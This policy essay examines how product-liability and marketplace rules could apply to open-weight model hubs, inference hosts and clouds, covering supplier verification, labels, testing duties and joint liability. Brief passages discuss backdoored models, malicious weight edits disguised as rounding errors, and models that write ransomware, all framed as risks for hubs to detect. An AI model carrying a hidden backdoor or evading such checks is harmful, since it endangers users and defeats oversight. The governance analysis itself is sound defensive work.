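Paid hosting resembles Fulfilled by Amazon, since the company holds the goods, takes the money and delivers. But Fireworks produces every answer on its own processors, while Amazon only passed on a sealed box. Restaurants, which the liability rule in the dog-collar case also covers, are perhaps a better comparison. A restaurant makes the meal even when it uses someone else's recipe, just as Fireworks produces the answers even though the model may come from Beijing.

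A hub stores model files and sends them to users, which goes beyond publishing a listing. But it doesn't take payment, set prices or stop uploaders and users from talking to each other, and the CPSC rejected Amazon's warehouse defence because Amazon did those things. Hugging Face is therefore closer to a real warehouse than Amazon was, except when it runs a Space. The cloud catalogue is the closest match to Amazon's marketplace because it takes payment and can remove a listing, even if another company does the computing.

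Other differences affect how a legislator would have to write the rules:

- A customs duty applies when a parcel crosses the border. A model may cross once, with every later copy made inside the country, so the law needs another trigger, such as the first time a company offers the model there.
- Often there is no sale. A rule that applies only to sales misses hubs, and one that applies to every upload includes students.
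- An inspector can measure a toy's small parts against a published limit. No agreed test establishes when a language model is safe enough.
- The CPSC ordered Amazon to refund buyers who proved they had destroyed a product. Someone who deletes a model may have kept another copy, and usually paid nothing that anyone could refund.

Free copying helps regulators in one respect, because a test of a weight file applies to every identical copy, at least when people run it with the same settings. A test of one toy, by contrast, reveals little about the next batch from the factory.

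### Seven duties in adapted form

| Duty | Trigger | Who must act | Adapted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the supplier | A business upload, or a highly capable model | Hub or cloud | A verified name, kept private for individuals |
| Local representative | A foreign developer earns money locally or releases a highly capable model | The developer appoints one; hosts and clouds check | An agent who accepts legal papers and safety orders |
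| Origin label and file integrity | Every upload | The uploader declares; the hub checks | Parent model, changes made, file hash and scan result |
| Notice and action | A report with evidence | Hub, host or cloud | A warning, restricted access or removal, with an appeal |
| Warn past downloaders | A confirmed fault that endangers users | Hub or host | Messages to accounts, and an alert that software can read |
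| Test before listing | A model near the frontier in a dangerous ability | The developer submits it; hubs and hosts check | A published result before general access |
| Standby liability | Nobody can sue the developer, or it can't pay | Paid host or product company | Compensation for defects, recoverable from the developer |

### Knowing who supplied a model

The EU already requires marketplaces to verify traders, and a hub could fairly easily do the same for businesses. Verifying everyone would end anonymous publishing, which some people need, such as an engineer in China who uploads a model that discusses Tiananmen frankly. The hub could therefore ask individuals for a name only when the model is highly capable, and release that name only to a court. An altered copy would inherit its parent's status, so Audnai would have to identify itself for GLM-5.3, but a hobbyist retraining a small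 Qwen model would not. Uploaders could still evade the check by giving a false name or using a foreign hub.

A US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, already includes a version of the local-representative duty. It would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent to accept legal papers before making an AI system available in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. The US Congress text of the bill also provides for a public registry, which a host could presumably check in a minute. Digital Policy Alert's *Business registration requirement* lists the bill as introduced on 29 September 2025 and still under deliberation. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

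As with consumer goods, the agent may have only a rented address and no money to pay a judgment. That matters less if the developer has American income. Someone who won a judgment against Moonshot, for example, could ask the court to seize the payments Amazon owed it. If the developer earns nothing in the country, the agent can do little more than receive legal papers, which is a reason to limit the duty to developers with local revenue or very capable models.

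Labelling is the least burdensome duty to carry over to models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a structured template that would work on Hugging Face and in catalogues such as Amazon Bedrock. Its fields follow the EU's documentation form and include training data, limitations and intended uses. Software can immediately flag an empty field, but missing information is much harder to detect in free text. A hub could add fields for the parent model and the changes made to it, and accept "unknown" as an answer, so that only knowingly false statements would be penalised.

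File integrity checks have to cover code as well as weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face that found more than 4,000 different architectures and a growing share of models that need custom code. Users who load one of those models run the uploader's code. A hub should scan that code and tie the result to the exact version it scanned, so that the uploader can't replace it unnoticed.

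Labels are useful for tracing, though Just Security is right that they mean little without test results if the aim is to tell a buyer whether a model is safe. If someone finds a serious fault in a Qwen model, the hub needs to know which of the model's many descendants may share it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model's use restrictions often get lost when someone uploads a derivative. A hub could prevent some of this by automatically copying the parent's licence and warnings onto the derivative's page.

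### Acting on faults after release

Gorwa and Veale accept that a hub can't analyse every model itself. They recommend that complaints come with packs of evidence, and that hubs have outside analysts to call on, use friction and restricted access as well as removal, and let uploaders appeal. For a model that writes ransomware, the pack might contain the file's hash, the prompts and settings used to test the model, and its answers. Hub staff could then repeat the test instead of arguing over the model's description.

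Evidence packs don't suit every complaint. Nobody should generate child abuse images to prove that a model can produce them, so the hub would need to rely on a body with legal authority to test for that. Berlin's complaint about DeepSeek depended on Chinese law, so no set of prompts would have settled it.

Hubs under legal threat might remove models after bogus complaints, as Dutch internet providers did with a text from 1871. Restricting a model during the review, instead of removing it, would limit the damage, so a student whose model drew a false complaint would lose casual visitors for a few days but keep the page. The law could also let a hub keep its protection unless it ignored an official order or evidence that its staff could reproduce. The EU's two-working-day limit for marketplaces seems workable for official orders, but staff may need longer to repeat a test on a very large model.

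Ordinary software offers a better example than product recalls of how to warn past downloaders. Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, writes on dri.es that its security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then releases the fix with a notice telling site owners to upgrade. A hub and a model's developer could do the same with a newly discovered backdoor. Tse and colleagues caution that a fix for an open model works only if people with copies choose to install it.

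Hubs would struggle to notify users of a faulty model directly, because many people download models without an account and a register of who downloaded what would be a privacy risk. A public list of faulty files would avoid most of this problem. Programs such as vLLM could compute a model's hash as they load it, compare it with the list on the user's own machine, and display any warning. Compressed copies have different hashes, so the list would need to include known descendants. The duty to warn should cover only faults that endanger the user, such as a backdoor, because telling everyone that a model had lost its safeguards would help criminals find it.

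### Testing before listing

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access for every model, American or foreign, depend on tests for hacking, bioweapons and loss-of-control risks. If a later test revealed a new danger, the regulator could withdraw the model. Withdrawal works well for a hosted service, but for a published model it would stop only new downloads and new hosting.

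A hub would only check whether a highly capable model has a published result from these tests, not run them itself. If the testers missed their deadline, the hub could list the model with restricted access instead of waiting indefinitely. Hosts would check for the same result and then test their own service.

Checking before publication is much easier for Spaces that already run on Hugging Face's machines. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked what review the company applied before an image-editing Space became public. A single test prompt would have caught most of the models Bouchaud and Semenzin tried.

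The framework by Tse and colleagues also makes platforms responsible for checking customers and monitoring usage. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced it jointly with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework sorts models into three zones. Green models get a full release. Yellow models need precautions by both the developer and the hosting platforms, such as staged release or access for vetted users only. Red models stay unpublished until a new evaluation. Z.ai benefits from passing the checks and monitoring on to platforms, but its support for the framework makes it harder to argue that only foreign governments want platforms to check customers.

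Developers can publish an untested model elsewhere, as the 30-day example showed. MacCarthy accepts that hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and proposes cooperation with China as the remedy. Without that cooperation, a testing rule would mainly govern what American companies sell.

### Paying when the developer is out of reach

The AI LEAD Act treats a "deployer" much as Illinois law treats a shop. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the deployer can seek dismissal from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to take its place and can then try to recover the money.

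Leake & Andersson describe a deployer as someone who uses or operates an AI product for their own personal or commercial purposes. This definition probably includes Fireworks but not a hub that only stores files. Read literally, it also includes a person who runs Qwen at home to plan holidays, so a standby duty for models would need to be limited to companies that sell access to models or build products with them.

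*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for commercial liability of this kind because controls on distribution don't work well when anyone can copy the file. It counts platform hosts among the companies that would be liable under the EU's new directive for foreseeable harm from missing safeguards. This overstates the risk to a free hub, which the directive mostly does not cover, but reasonably describes the risk to a company selling a model's answers.

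A small host might respond to the duty by dropping all foreign models, in which case the duty would work like the ban that the 2025 draft order could have become. The duty itself is milder, because the host would pay only for harm from a proven defect. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma recommend scaling liability to an organisation's capacity, so that Meta or Nvidia bears more than a university. That would protect small hosts, but somebody injured through one would receive less compensation than somebody injured through Microsoft unless the law also required insurance.

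### From leaving hubs alone to joint liability

The lightest published proposal comes from Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, who wants regulators to leave the research layer open and concentrate on applications, where concrete harm occurs. He argues that an AI hiring tool should comply with employment law whatever model it runs on. The Next Web calls the argument self-serving, since his company distributes the layer he wants left alone. He is surely right about hiring tools, but a criminal who downloads a model to write ransomware isn't selling an application that a regulator could inspect.

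Buytaert goes a little further and would hold distributors responsible for provenance and file integrity. He compares his approach to road safety, in which manufacturers certify cars, drivers pass tests, and a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk. The comparison supports heavier duties for inference hosts than his short list suggests, because a host can see users' prompts much as a bartender can see a customer. A hub is more like a shop that sells sealed bottles, since it doesn't see how people use the models they download.

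Gorwa and Veale's recommendations come next in strictness, because they would have hubs judge complaints as well as display information. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a stricter plan. The US government would publish voluntary testing standards, cloud providers and large customers would adopt them, and federal purchasing rules would follow. The plan is based on federal guidelines for protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice and became a contractual condition for defence suppliers. The test results would later support ICTS restrictions on hosting particular Chinese models. Mandatory testing for market access is stricter still, because it would exclude untested models from the start.

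The strictest proposal is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A "distributor" would include any business that makes such a model available by hosting, licensing or reselling it, or by providing API access. If a defective model caused harm, the developer, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable, provided that their own conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause.

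Suppose a court awards $2 million and assigns 60% of the responsibility to a developer in Beijing, 30% to a product company and 10% to the host. Under joint liability, the injured person can collect the full $2 million from the host. The host can then pursue the developer for $1.2 million and the product company for $600,000, but if neither can pay, the host bears the full $2 million despite being only 10% responsible. If each party owed only its own share, the host would pay $200,000 and the injured person could be left $1.8 million short. The main disagreement about joint liability is over who should bear the loss when the other parties can't pay.

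The Future of Life Institute bill excludes from liability anyone whose contribution was too remote from the harm. A hub could use this as a defence, but it would have to argue the point in court for each model. The bill also applies to future harm from models released before it took effect, so a hub could face claims over copies it can no longer withdraw.

### Origin or capability

A rule based on origin is easy to apply when the developer uploads its own model. It also fits concerns about secret government orders and political slant. Origin is a poor guide to the risk of hacking or bioweapons, however, because an attack does the same harm wherever the model was developed.

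An origin rule also weakens the incentive to test, since a Chinese developer has no reason to submit a model that will be banned whatever the result. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* tries to combine standards that any model could pass with restrictions on Chinese models. Its author believes that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. If one did pass, the case for restricting it would be much weaker unless the government explained what the standards had missed.

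Capability rules need a threshold, and most drafts use training compute. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per active weight per training token. A model that uses 40 billion weights at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A hub can count the weights in a file, but it would have to trust the developer's figure for training tokens. Distillation can also produce a capable model with too little compute to reach the threshold.

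The Future of Life Institute bill suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a developer, but a company also qualifies if it develops or controls a frontier model. The bill defines frontier models by what they could do without meaningful human control, including causing "severe psychological harm", which many ordinary chatbots could arguably do. Hubs would therefore have trouble telling which files the law covered, and might remove far more than legislators intended.

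Tse and colleagues would set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones and measure each model with its safeguards removed. They would also base scrutiny on how far a model is behind the closed frontier, with light treatment for models well below it. A test based only on that distance could miss real danger, because a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 will look unremarkable in a year or two but could still break into a hospital that hasn't improved its defences. Tse and colleagues partly address this by also considering how well society can absorb the harm and by asking developers to review cumulative risk across releases.

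Research exemptions should depend on the access people have, because a "research only" label is easy to add. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Meta's licence reportedly failed to keep its models out of military use. It favours releasing risky capabilities to vetted users and letting others use a model in a controlled environment without getting its weights. The controlled environment would suit someone testing for political slant, but not researchers who need to examine the weights, such as Hughes and colleagues with their backdoored models. A hub could let these researchers store such models in a restricted area, with a named institution responsible for access.

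### Protection for hosts that follow a standard

Under the Future of Life Institute bill, no amount of testing would guarantee a host protection from lawsuits over a foreign developer's mistakes, because complying with a regulation or voluntary standard does not by itself defeat a claim. This stops companies from escaping liability just by meeting a weak or outdated standard. It also gives a cautious host a reason to drop models it could have offered safely with good filters.

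A compromise would protect a host that follows an official standard from standby liability for defects in the developer's model, but not from liability for ignoring a specific warning. The standard would have to expire regularly, since the best open model's hacking score more than doubled in about two months. If the agency didn't keep the standard current, hosts would be protected for using tests that were no longer very informative.

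The protection should also cover honest disclosure. Nobel and colleagues warn that openness makes a developer easier to sue, because its documents give plaintiffs evidence that a closed company would keep secret. If a hub requires developers to list known risks and lawyers then use those lists against them, developers will list very few.

Customers also need some protection from cautious hosts. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes cloud providers adding their own monitoring to the developer's. The developer can't turn off this added monitoring, and the customer can't configure it or appeal its decisions. A host that earned legal protection by filtering could be required to offer quick human review to customers in situations like that of Hugging Face's security staff in July.

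### Three cases

Suppose Z.ai develops a successor to GLM-5.3 that is better at hacking. The model reaches users in three ways.

| Rule | Z.ai uploads the model | An anonymous account uploads a compressed copy | An American firm sells a coding tool built on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese-origin models | Blocked | Blocked if the hub recognises the parent | Blocked only if the ban covers derivatives |
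| Capability test | Needed before general access | Original results apply if the hub confirms the match | Firm tests the finished tool |
| AI LEAD Act | Z.ai appoints an American agent | Probably nobody to sue behind the upload | Firm may stand in for Z.ai |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Z.ai is the manufacturer; hub and hosts may share liability | Hub may be the only party within reach | Firm, host and Z.ai may all be liable |

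In the first case, the developer is known to be Z.ai, and most of the useful work has to happen before the upload. With GLM-5.3, the company opened access through its own service before it published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues. A foreign government's testers could query the model during that interval, before criminals can copy it. Hugging Face would then check for a test result on the day of the upload. If Z.ai refused to cooperate, the model would still appear on ModelScope, but American hosts couldn't sell it until it had passed the test.

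An anonymously uploaded copy of a model is the hub's hardest case legally but one of the easier ones technically, because the hub can compare the copy with its stated parent. If the differences look mostly like small rounding errors, as they should, the hub can automatically attach the parent's label, warnings and test results. It doesn't need the uploader's name, because it knows what the file is. If whole layers have changed without explanation, the hub can restrict access until the uploader identifies themselves. The hub shouldn't certify any copy as safe, because a subtle malicious change might be mistaken for rounding errors.

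If that copy injured someone, the hub's position under a joint liability law would resemble Amazon's after The Furry Gang disappeared, because the uploader is anonymous and Z.ai is in Beijing. A hub that had checked the file and labelled it accurately would have a much stronger defence than Amazon did, since it would not have helped anyone hide what they were supplying.

Marketplace law is least needed for the coding tool, because the firm that sells it is American and chose the model, the permissions and the price. Warnick (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, warns that pending Illinois bills would make a manufacturer liable for design defects in another company's language model if it builds that model into its product, even though it may not fully understand the model. He advises companies to divide the risk with their model vendors in a written contract. A firm that downloaded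 its model free from Hugging Face probably has no such contract and would have to rely on its own tests and insurance.

If the firm went bankrupt, an injured person might seek compensation from the inference host that ran the tool's model. The case against the host is weaker than when it sells Z.ai's original model under its own terms, because the firm altered the weights privately and the host may have promised not to inspect them. Requiring the firm to carry insurance would protect the injured person without making the host inspect its customers' private models.
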